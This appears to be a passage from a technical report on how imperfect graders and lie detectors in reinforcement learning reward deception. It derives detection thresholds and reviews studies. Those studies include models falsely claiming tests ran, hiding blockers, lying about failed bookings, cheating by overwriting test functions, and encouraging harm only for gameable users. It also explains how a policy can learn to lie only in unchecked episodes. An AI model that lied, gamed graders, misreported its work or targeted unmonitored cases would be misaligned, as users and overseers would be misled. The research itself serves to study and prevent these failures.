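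Now suppose the agent has to attach a log, and the grader catches 80% of false claims and gives those it catches no extra credit. A true claim earns 0.9, and a false one earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58 on average. The table applies the end-point formula with β = 0.1.

| Answer | Starting share | After training, no evidence | After training, log attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no claim | 80% | 20% | 12% |
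| Makes a true claim | 10% | 40% | 84% |
| Makes a false claim | 10% | 40% | 3% |

Without the log, true and false claims both quadruple. They grow by the same factor because the grader's J is 0 among answers that make the claim, meaning it accepts true and false claims equally often. Both replace answers that say nothing, which earn less reward. Under coin-flip grading, no option would earn more on average, so the policy would only drift.

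The example is optimistic in starting with as many true claims as false ones, because claiming to have run a test takes less work than running it. If the starting policy makes nine false claims for every true one, training without the log makes both more common and keeps the ratio the same.

A grader that notices claims have become less reliable can give them less credit. If it believes a claim is 50% likely to be true, the claim adds 0.2 instead of 0.28. But an agent that ran the test loses as much credit as one that didn't, so the change discourages reporting tests as much as lying about them. A false claim would still earn more than saying nothing unless the grader's belief fell to zero.

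Checking one kind of claim can also shift false claims to kinds the grader cannot check. A false claim gets a reward of 0.78 when the grader has no evidence and 0.58 when it has a log. With β = 0.1, training therefore multiplies the odds of an uncheckable false claim relative to a checkable one by about 7.4. The invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' reading task fit this pattern, since the reward models were not given the passage.

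Even with the log, the false claim earns 0.08 more than an honest admission. An agent that gets caught loses only the bonus, so removing that advantage requires either perfect detection or a penalty for detected deception.

### Guessing against admitting ignorance

A policy can also make a claim without knowing whether it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Most benchmarks score models this way, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

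Grading errors add to this incentive. Let p be the chance that a guess is right. With a and b as the grader's acceptance rates for good and bad answers, the expected reward for guessing is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + pJ

If "I don't know" always scores 0, guessing scores higher on average whenever the grader has any chance of accepting the guess. Even when the policy has no chance of being right, a guess scores b on average, where b is the grader's false-positive rate, whether or not those false positives are random.

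For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, an error-free grader gives an average reward of 0.1. The grader from the earlier examples, which accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, gives 0.35. Suppose the policy can't tell which of its guesses are right, so it can only learn how often to guess on such questions. If it starts by guessing 10% of the time and β = 0.1, training raises that share to 23% with the error-free grader and 79% with the error-prone one. Random errors therefore favour guessing over not answering, whether or not the guess is persuasive.

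A guess of this kind need not be deceptive. If the grader has an answer key and checks only the date, "September 30, but I'm guessing" scores the same as "September 30". The unhedged answer becomes deceptive when the grader has no key and gives credit because it accepts the date as true. In either case, a user who later reads the unhedged answer may mistake the guess for knowledge.

Training can only reinforce guesses that the policy already makes, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces many of them. They show that a well-calibrated model produces false output at least roughly twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, provided there are many more possible errors than valid answers. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training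 text appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives that exam-style scoring makes these guesses persist, but they don't isolate the effect in a training run. They also cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so scoring is not the only influence on how often models make things up.

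They want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. The simplest change is to give some credit s for abstaining. A guess then pays only if b + pJ exceeds s, so the policy should answer when

p > (s − b)/J

Yue and Vance's experiments gave half a point for abstaining. With that reward and an error-free grader, the policy scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. False positives lower this threshold and false negatives raise it, which may explain the refusals under their strict judge.

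Another option is to keep "I don't know" at 0 and subtract points for a wrong answer. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, because an answer with a chance t of being right then has an expected score of t − (1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 0. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points, and 90% needs 9.

These penalties depend on the grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The policy gains by answering when the chance that the grader will accept its answer, b + pJ, exceeds the threshold t. The same error-prone grader accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With a threshold of 75%, the policy therefore abstains unless it is more than 90% likely to be right. A threshold of 90% makes it abstain even when it is certain, while a threshold of 25% never discourages a guess.

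When the grader can't check a claim, J is 0 and the chance of acceptance doesn't depend on p. If the grader accepts 80% of such claims because they usually sound plausible, a 75% threshold still rewards a claim that has no chance of being true.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

A claim can become checkable once someone acts on it and the grader sees what happens to them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated customers and a chatbot that gave shopping advice. For each conversation, the chatbot had a table of three products with their prices and eight features. The customer couldn't see the list of features and had to ask. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared pairs of conversations to judge which gave better service.

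Liang and colleagues' set-up covers a case that Lang and colleagues deliberately left out. In Lang and colleagues' model, observations depend only on what happened. Here, the customers learned about the products from the chatbot, so the policy wrote the evidence its grader relied on.

In the standard version, the customer gave feedback before finding out whether the product met the requirement, and in the hindsight version, after finding out. A separate scale measured the customer's actual gain. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

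Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on each kind of feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while customers' real gains fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and real gains rose, and the gains ended above zero, even when customers learned only part of the outcome. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast when it recommended restaurants and advised students on courses.

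In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three available had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. The lie sounds like better service until the television arrives, but on the researchers' scale, a customer who believes it and buys a television scores −1, while one who hears the truth and leaves scores 0.

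These claims are plain lies, and the grader rewarded them because it judged them true. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deception than the arithmetic shortcuts were. The effect also seems to extend beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the shopping chatbots on three general benchmarks that cover truthfulness, hallucination, sycophancy and privacy. Chatbots trained on immediate feedback did worse than before training, and those trained on hindsight feedback did better.

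Hindsight helps because the chatbot's advice can influence what the customer buys but can't change the product itself. Liang and colleagues extend this argument to simulated outcomes. A model that predicts outcomes will make mistakes, but if its input doesn't include the chatbot's advice, those mistakes don't depend on the advice, and distorting the advice doesn't earn the chatbot more reward.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the graders in training, so the size of the effect depends on how easily a sales pitch sways that model. A study with real users supports the direction of the effect, since participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbot. Grading by outcomes also tests only the claims that people act on. If a chatbot falsely says that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, the customer may leave and never learn that the claim was false.

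### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

When an agent reports on its own work, the easiest thing to hide from a grader who reads only the report is something that went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. On most other alignment tests they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), relays an overview that refers to "known obstacles", which suggests that the models had noticed the problems they left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

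A report that doesn't mention a missing file is like the silent log in the NumPy example. A grader who assumes that silence means success will give the report nearly full credit, while a grader who reads about the missing file may mark the task as incomplete. Training on such grades would favour reports that leave out the missing file.

Nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-6.2. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly, but that is an impression from use, not evidence of how OpenAI graded the model in training. Pressure to be brief could produce the same omissions, and OpenAI advertises that both models do demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions. This shows that the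 models can report obstacles when told to, but it fits either explanation. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with graders who see the full record of the agent's actions and one with graders who see only its report.

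## Detection probability and the size of the penalty

In the earlier example with the attached log, the grader caught 80% of false claims, but they still earned more on average than the honest admission because a caught claim lost only its bonus. If the grader gave caught claims 0.3 instead of 0.5, a false claim would earn 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 on average, less than the honest admission.

### The break-even detection rate

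Let H be the reward for an honest answer, G the reward for a deceptive answer that gets past the grader, and C the reward for one that the grader catches. If the grader catches a deceptive answer with probability d, that answer earns dC + (1 − d)G on average. Training favours honesty when this is less than H, so the detection rate has to exceed

d* = (G − H)/(G − C)

With rewards of 2, 1 and −1 for G, H and C, d* is 1/3. A deceptive answer earns 1.25 on average at a detection rate of 25%, and 0.5 at 50%. Small changes in the detection rate near d* have large effects. Under the end-point formula with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of deception by about 12 at a detection rate of 25% and divides them by about 7 at 40%.

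If G equals H, d* is 0 and any detection helps. This was the case in Moya and colleagues' digit task, where wrong answers that passed earned the same as correct ones. Their correction method audited each accepted answer with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25. At all three rates, correct answers became more common and the wrong answers that used to pass became rarer.

Graders also flag honest answers by mistake. If a share φ of honest answers gets C instead of H, honesty earns less and the break-even rate rises:

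d* = (G − H + φ(H − C))/(G − C)

With the same rewards and 10% of honest answers wrongly flagged, honesty earns 0.8 on average and d* rises from 1/3 to 0.4.

### What a larger penalty can do

The table keeps G at 2 and H at 1 and varies only the reward for a caught deception.

| Reward when caught (C) | d*, no false flags | d*, 10% of honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
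| −1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| −8 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Without false flags, a large enough penalty can make up for a low detection rate, as long as the rate is above zero. With false flags, the required detection rate d* never falls below the false-flag rate φ, because the grader also penalizes some honest answers. Even a very large penalty therefore works only if the grader flags deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

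A penalty can also be too small to work at any detection rate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling. If a monitor flagged the program, it lost 1.5, 3 or 6 points, depending on the run.

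The model was solving about 35% of problems when cheating began to increase rapidly, so an honest attempt earned about 1.55 points on average. With the smallest penalty, a caught cheat still earned 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, more than an honest attempt, so even perfect detection would not have removed the incentive to cheat. Ignoring false flags, d* is 0.65 for the middle penalty and 0.33 for the largest.

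The results fit this arithmetic. Light penalties did not reduce cheating, and heavier ones suppressed it in more runs. But with the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. The cheating in this experiment was a coding shortcut rather than lying.

### Why group normalization weakens the penalty

The formula for d* compares average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, which are each reward's difference from the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers are honest and score 1, and the eighth is deceptive. If the grader misses the deception and gives that answer 2, the group's mean is 1.125 and its standard deviation is 0.354, so the answer's advantage is 0.875/0.354, or about +2.47. If the grader catches it and gives it −1, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation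 is 0.707, and the advantage is about −2.47. With a C of −100, the advantage would still be about −2.47, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion as the answer's distance from the mean.

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. The earlier figure of 2.65 for a lone pass in a group of eight used the version that divides by eight. *ViRA* (2026) gives both formulas and proves that GRPO's advantages stay the same when all rewards in a group are rescaled or shifted. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a formula that also gives 2.47 for one accepted answer in eight.

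A rare deceptive answer therefore has an average advantage of

2.47(1 − d) − 2.47d = 2.47(1 − 2d)

This is positive whenever d is below 1/2, whatever the sizes of G and C. The calculation is original to this report. It assumes that deception is rare enough for a group to contain at most one deceptive answer, that all honest answers in the group get the same score, and that G > H > C. It leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

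With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, group normalization raises the break-even detection rate for rare deception from 1/3 to 1/2. At a detection rate of 40%, a deceptive answer receives an average reward of 0.8, compared with 1 for an honest answer, but its average advantage is about +0.49, so deception becomes more common. With a mild penalty of C = 0.5, normalization instead lowers the break-even rate, from d* = 0.67 to 1/2.

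Once deception is common, groups contain several deceptive answers with different outcomes, and the size of the penalty matters again. The next table repeats the calculation for groups of eight with more deceptive answers, still with G at 2 and H at 1.

| Deceptive answers in the group | Break-even, C = −1 | Break-even, C extremely low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
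| No normalization | 0.33 | Close to 0 |

So a severe penalty has the least effect when deception is rare, which is when a developer would most want to stop it.

A reward model rarely gives honest answers identical scores, and variation among those scores brings the break-even detection rate back towards d*. A lone deceptive answer breaks even at a detection rate of 0.49 if the honest scores in the group have a standard deviation of 0.1, at 0.41 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and at 0.37 if it is 1. The problem is therefore worst with pass/fail graders on prompts where every honest answer passes or every honest answer fails.

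*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related effect in agents trained with GRPO. When the main rewards in a group are tied, normalization cancels the coefficient on any small extra reward, so even a small difference in that reward produces full-size advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two answers, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference.

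Developers can avoid this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that this produced faster improvement and higher peak rewards with graded scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results when rewards are noisy, but little difference when they are sparse and noise-free. Neither paper tested penalties for deception.

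### Frequent fines and rare ones

Without the division, the formula treats the probability of detection and the size of the fine as interchangeable. A fine of 50 on 2% of answers lowers the policy's average reward as much as a fine of 5 on 20% of them, and Gary Becker's economic model of crime predicts that the two deter equally well. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by training Qwen3-1.7B on the scores of a flawed reward model. They audited a random share of answers, replacing the score with one from a more trusted pair of reward models and fining the answer if the first score had been much too high.

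They did not divide by the standard deviation, and they kept the product of the audit rate and the fine multiplier at 1. Model judges then compared the policy's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Audit rate | Fine multiplier | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Rare large fines produced advantages as low as −28.7, so a few fined answers dominated each update, whereas the lowest advantage with 20% audits was −7.5. More frequent audits also put more trusted scores into training, which could improve the policy without any deterrence. But audits at a 5% rate with no fine raised the win rate by only 1.4 points over no audits, so the researchers think deterrence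 explains most of the effect. They measured answer quality, not how often the policies lied.

Group normalization would prevent such extreme advantages, but only by discarding the size of the penalty. In an otherwise tied group, penalties of 5 and 50 would have the same effect, which is another reason to put limited resources into frequent checks.

### Why an average detection rate misleads

Graders catch some lies much more easily than others. Suppose an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, an honest answer 1 and a caught lie −1, so lying and honesty earn the same on average if the grader catches 1/3 of lies. Suppose also that 90% of a policy's answers are honest, 9% are crude lies that the grader catches 90% of the time, and 1% are subtle lies that it catches 20% of the time. The grader catches 83% of all lies, far above the break-even rate. But a crude lie earns −0.7 on average, while a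 subtle one earns 1.4, more than an honest answer.

The replicator equation shows what happens next.

| Time | Honest | Crude lies | Subtle lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 28% |
| 6 | 89.1% | Under 0.1% | 10.9% | 20% |
| 12 | 42.6% | Under 0.1% | 57.4% | 20% |

By time 2, lying has dropped from 10% of answers to less than 3%, but most of the remaining lies are the kind that get more reward on average than an honest answer would. A developer who measured the rate of lying at that point might conclude that the penalty was working.

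A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would keep the subtle lies from rising above about 38% of answers. An ordinary policy gradient would also slow their growth, because honest answers are so common that they would take most of the probability the crude lies lose. The subtle lies could then stay rare throughout the training run. Shang and colleagues describe the same trap, but here it helps the developer.

Setting C below −3 would make the subtle lies unprofitable under the plain formula. Under group normalization, no penalty would make them unprofitable while the lies are rare and honest answers are tied, because the grader catches the lies less than half the time.

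Wong and colleagues' coding experiment shows how much the pattern of a monitor's errors matters. They simulated monitors by flipping the true labels at random, which gave every cheat the same chance of going undetected. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the results followed these expected values. Two realistic monitors, one based on the model's internal activity and one a language model, did no better than simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy, and often did worse. Most runs with the realistic monitors ended in cheating. In the first three runs against the language-model monitor, its accuracy fell by 43% during training.

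### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is the most direct test of these ideas with actual lies. It studies a labelling scheme called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), in which a lie detector screens each answer. A careful but expensive labeller reviews the flagged answers, and a cheap labeller, whom lies can fool, handles the rest.

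Cundy and Gleave built a dataset called DolusChat, with about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example contains background facts given to an AI assistant, at least one of them sensitive, along with a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a fault in its filter. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. They counted an answer as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it.

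The detector was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples. Moving its threshold varied the share of lies it caught between about 35% and 99.8%. It flagged few truthful answers at the usual settings, but over 10% of them when the threshold was set to catch more than 99% of lies.

A fixed rule replaced the labellers. It scored an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1, then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert these scores into choices between the two answers. It chose an undetected lie over a truthful answer about 73% of the time, and a detected lie over a truthful answer about 12% of the time. The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which a follow-up study corrects.

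Cundy and Gleave used these choices to train policies in two ways. First, they fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the policy with GRPO, normalizing rewards within groups of eight answers and setting β to 0.1. Second, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers without sampling new ones from the policy. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

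With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the share of lies the detector caught. More than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, but the policies were mostly honest when it caught more than about 90%. For example, one policy lied in 8% of answers after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and another lied in 93% after training with one that caught 57%.

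With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The untrained Llama model already lied in about 22% of its answers, often in scenarios where someone was forcing the assistant to lie, so DPO added little deception, if any. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to a question and learns from the reward model's score for each, while DPO trains on only one fixed pair.

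The effect of the KL penalty's size, β, depended on the detector. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, changing β made much less difference. DPO policies showed no significant effect.

These results concern lies, since the policy's answers to users contradicted the background facts. But the labellers were simulated, so no person or judge model formed a false belief that affected the reward. Every training comparison also paired a truthful answer with a lie, so the policy could not increase its reward by giving a better honest answer.

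### Why the switch came above one-third

With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the formula gives a break-even detection rate of 1/3, about half the rate at which the policies actually switched. The gap probably arises mainly because the detector gives the same answer the same score every time, so a particular lie is either always caught or never caught. A detection rate of 70% applies to the lies in the dataset, but the policy could write others. The GRPO policies' lies almost always got past the training detector, so most of them probably earned a reward much closer to 2 than to the average of −0.1 for lies in the dataset.

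Even a detector that catches 95% of lies misses some, which raises the opposite question of why the policies became honest at all. The policies were trained on a reward model's scores, not directly on the detector's verdicts. The reward model could reward undetected lies only if its training data included enough of them for it to tell them apart from detected ones. As the detection rate rises, the data contains fewer undetected lies.

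To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second type of reward model on the true reward values instead of the choices. It needed fewer examples, and policies trained with it became honest only above a detection rate of about 75%. In that comparison, they put the threshold for the ordinary reward model at about 60%, lower than in their main results, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The reward model's limits don't fully explain the switch either. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognized rose from about 35% to 55%, while deception rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest improvement in recognition could alone cause such a large increase in deception.

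Turning rewards into choices also raises the break-even rate slightly. If the reward model can't tell detected lies from undetected ones, it prefers lies whenever they win more than half of all comparisons with the truth. Undetected lies win 73% of the time and detected ones 12%, so lies as a whole win less than half once the detector catches 38% of them. A larger penalty could lower this rate only to 32%, even if detected lies never won, because a labeller can't do more than reject an answer.

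Group normalization could raise the break-even rate further. Under the assumptions above, it could raise the rate to at most 1/2 for rare lies, and probably less here because the reward model's scores for honest answers varied. None of these averages reaches 70%, so the difference between the dataset's lies and the policy's own lies looks like the most important factor.

### Replication on larger models

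In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting point.

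High detection rates again produced mostly honest policies, and low ones produced more deception, but the change was more gradual. After reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 70% of lies, the share of answers in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy lied rose from 39% to 57.5% under the original judging instructions, and from 47% to 74% under stricter instructions that also count misleading omissions. The averaged formula predicts that deception should have shrunk at this detection rate.

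With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The largest model had only one run. Larger models also lied less before any of this training, with rates below 20% compared with about 80% for the smallest, so the largest model's 14% may be mostly earlier lying that training failed to remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a policy's final deception rate depended about equally on how often it lied before reinforcement learning and on how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies.

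Both studies also tested a cheaper version in which every flagged answer gets −1, including honest ones. Cundy and Gleave's preliminary results showed more deception at detection rates above 90%, and they thought false flags might be the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this, even when the detector flagged about half of the honest answers in the 8-billion-parameter runs. Their result is consistent with the formula that includes false flags, which gives a d* of 0.67 when φ is 0.5, well below the 99% detection rate in those runs.

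Their detector also had a blind spot, much like the one for subtle lies in the earlier example. In the test answers, some models lied because an added instruction told them to, and others lied spontaneously, without one. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Spontaneous lies were only 9% and 4% of all the lies in the test, so they barely affected the overall score.

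At those detection rates, a spontaneous lie would earn 1.73 or 1.94 on average under the experiment's rewards, almost as much as an undetected lie. However, many of these lies were mild. They misled through omission or selective framing, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The test also shows only which lies the detector misses, not whether training would make them more common.

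## How often deception gets a chance to pay

The spontaneous lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector missed carried almost no risk of a penalty, but they were also rare. Training can spread a lie only if the policy produces it often enough for the grader to reward it.

Three of these frequencies are easy to confuse. Suppose a coding agent's propensity to falsely claim that it ran the tests is 5%, meaning it does so in 5% of its answers. Suppose also that 30% of its tasks leave no log, and that a false claim would go undetected only on those tasks. Then f, the share of episodes where a false claim would go undetected, is 30%. The acceptance rate is the share of the agent's actual false claims that get past the grader. It equals f if the agent lies equally often on every task, but rises to 100% if the agent lies only on tasks without a log. An acceptance rate well above f therefore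 suggests that the policy lies more often where it would go undetected.

### When the policy cannot recognize unchecked episodes

A lie earns G in an unchecked episode and C in a checked one. If nothing in the prompt shows which is which, the policy can only learn a single rate of lying for both, so lying has to pay on average. The break-even condition behind d* then applies, with f in place of 1 − d, and training favours lying when

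f > (H − C)/(G − C)

With rewards of 2, 1 and −1 for G, H and C, the threshold is 2/3.

### When it can recognize them

If the prompt shows whether a log exists, the policy can learn a separate rate of lying for each kind of episode. Let u be the share of lies among its answers in unchecked episodes. Only those episodes affect u directly, so the growth equation becomes

du/dt = η f u²(1 − u)² (G − H)

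Because G is larger than H, u grows whenever f is above zero, though more slowly when f is smaller. If f is 2%, u takes about 660 units of time to rise from 10% to 50%, instead of 13.

Under a KL penalty, the policy that training converges to does not depend on f, because the extra reward and the penalty both apply in the same episodes. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of lying in unchecked episodes by about 22,000, whether those episodes make up 2% or 60% of the total. Lying in checked episodes dies out. A policy that lies in every unchecked episode may therefore lie in only 2% of its answers overall, and would look honest in an average over all episodes.

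Most cues are less reliable than a missing log. Under the same rewards, lying in episodes with a given cue earns more reward on average than honesty if more than 2/3 of those episodes are unchecked, or odds of more than 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the rarer unchecked episodes are overall, the more the cue has to raise the odds that an episode is unchecked to reach that threshold.

| Share of unchecked episodes (f) | How many times more common the cue must be in unchecked episodes |
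|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 2% | 98 |

These calculations assume that the policy already distinguishes checked from unchecked episodes. Large networks share parameters across prompts, so penalties in checked episodes can also reduce lying in unchecked ones. If f is below 2/3 and the policy learns the cue slowly, lying may disappear before the policy learns to limit it to unchecked episodes.

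### Learning to target 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a case with a very small f and a clear cue. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a therapy chatbot for simulated users who were tempted by harmful behavior such as gambling, drug use or theft. Another copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Some users, called gameable, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior, while the rest preferred replies that discouraged it. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

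Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of other users. It scored the same as the untrained model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, as expected if the behaviour appears only with a rare kind of user.

The cue doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

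In another follow-up, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer from later replies which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, and the table above suggests why. The ratio of the two rates is 3.75. A cue 3.75 times as common among gameable users as among others would be strong enough for lying to earn more reward on average when f is 50%, but far too weak when f is 2%.

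Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade its answer. It can then learn only strategies that work on raters on average, which puts it back under the threshold for f.

Williams and colleagues trained the model with repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) rather than a policy gradient method. KTO learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. In each round, the model held new conversations, and the researchers ranked them by the user's rating. They labelled the top sixteenth good and the bottom sixteenth bad.

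This selection could increase the influence of a minority of users. The published algorithm ranks conversations by reward, but it is unclear whether it ranks conversations with both kinds of user together. If it does, and if encouraging replies to gameable users get the highest ratings, the 2% of users who are gameable could supply up to 32% of the good examples. GRPO has no such selection step and compares answers to the same prompt, so 2% of users would supply about 2% of the groups.

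Policy gradients should also favour encouraging replies, because these replies get higher rewards on prompts from gameable users. Williams and colleagues also expect other methods to find the same behaviour, since they attribute it to the flawed feedback. They got similar results in preliminary tests with a form of expert iteration, which trains only on the best-rated conversations, though it learned more slowly and less reliably. Other methods are less likely to match the original speed. Besides the ranking, the graded ratings probably helped, because a slightly more supportive reply could get a slightly higher score. A pass/fail grader would not reward the policy for such gradual changes.

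The 2% result concerns harmful encouragement more than deception. The gameable users wanted approval and got it, so their high ratings did not depend on a false belief about the reply.

In a second task in the same study, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel or event, and the booking tool returned an error. With training, the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, which raised its ratings. This is deception in the sense defined earlier, but no user could see the error, so f was close to 1 and the model did not need to choose which users to deceive. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

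### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A grader may have many flaws, and a policy will not find them all at once. Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure (propensity times acceptance rate) predicts which flaw the policy exploits first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, and the only reward was the verdict of a model judge that had a reference answer. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including stray symbols, stock openings with nothing after them, and bare assertions that the answer is correct.

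The model almost never wrote these worthless answers on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it on correct solutions it had written, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these percentages were assigned differently for each of three starting policies. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled each policy to measure its propensities and tested each judge on 471 problems to measure its acceptance rates. The expected number of rewarded answers of a given kind per update is the exposure for that kind multiplied by 256, the number of answers in each update.

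The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in 2.

The worthless answers had made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would normally expect. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure had either lower propensity or lower acceptance. The table shows one run from each of two pairs.

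| Run | Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per update | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| A | Claim that a proof exists, without the proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Claim that a proof exists, without the proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| B | Text imitating a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

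The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

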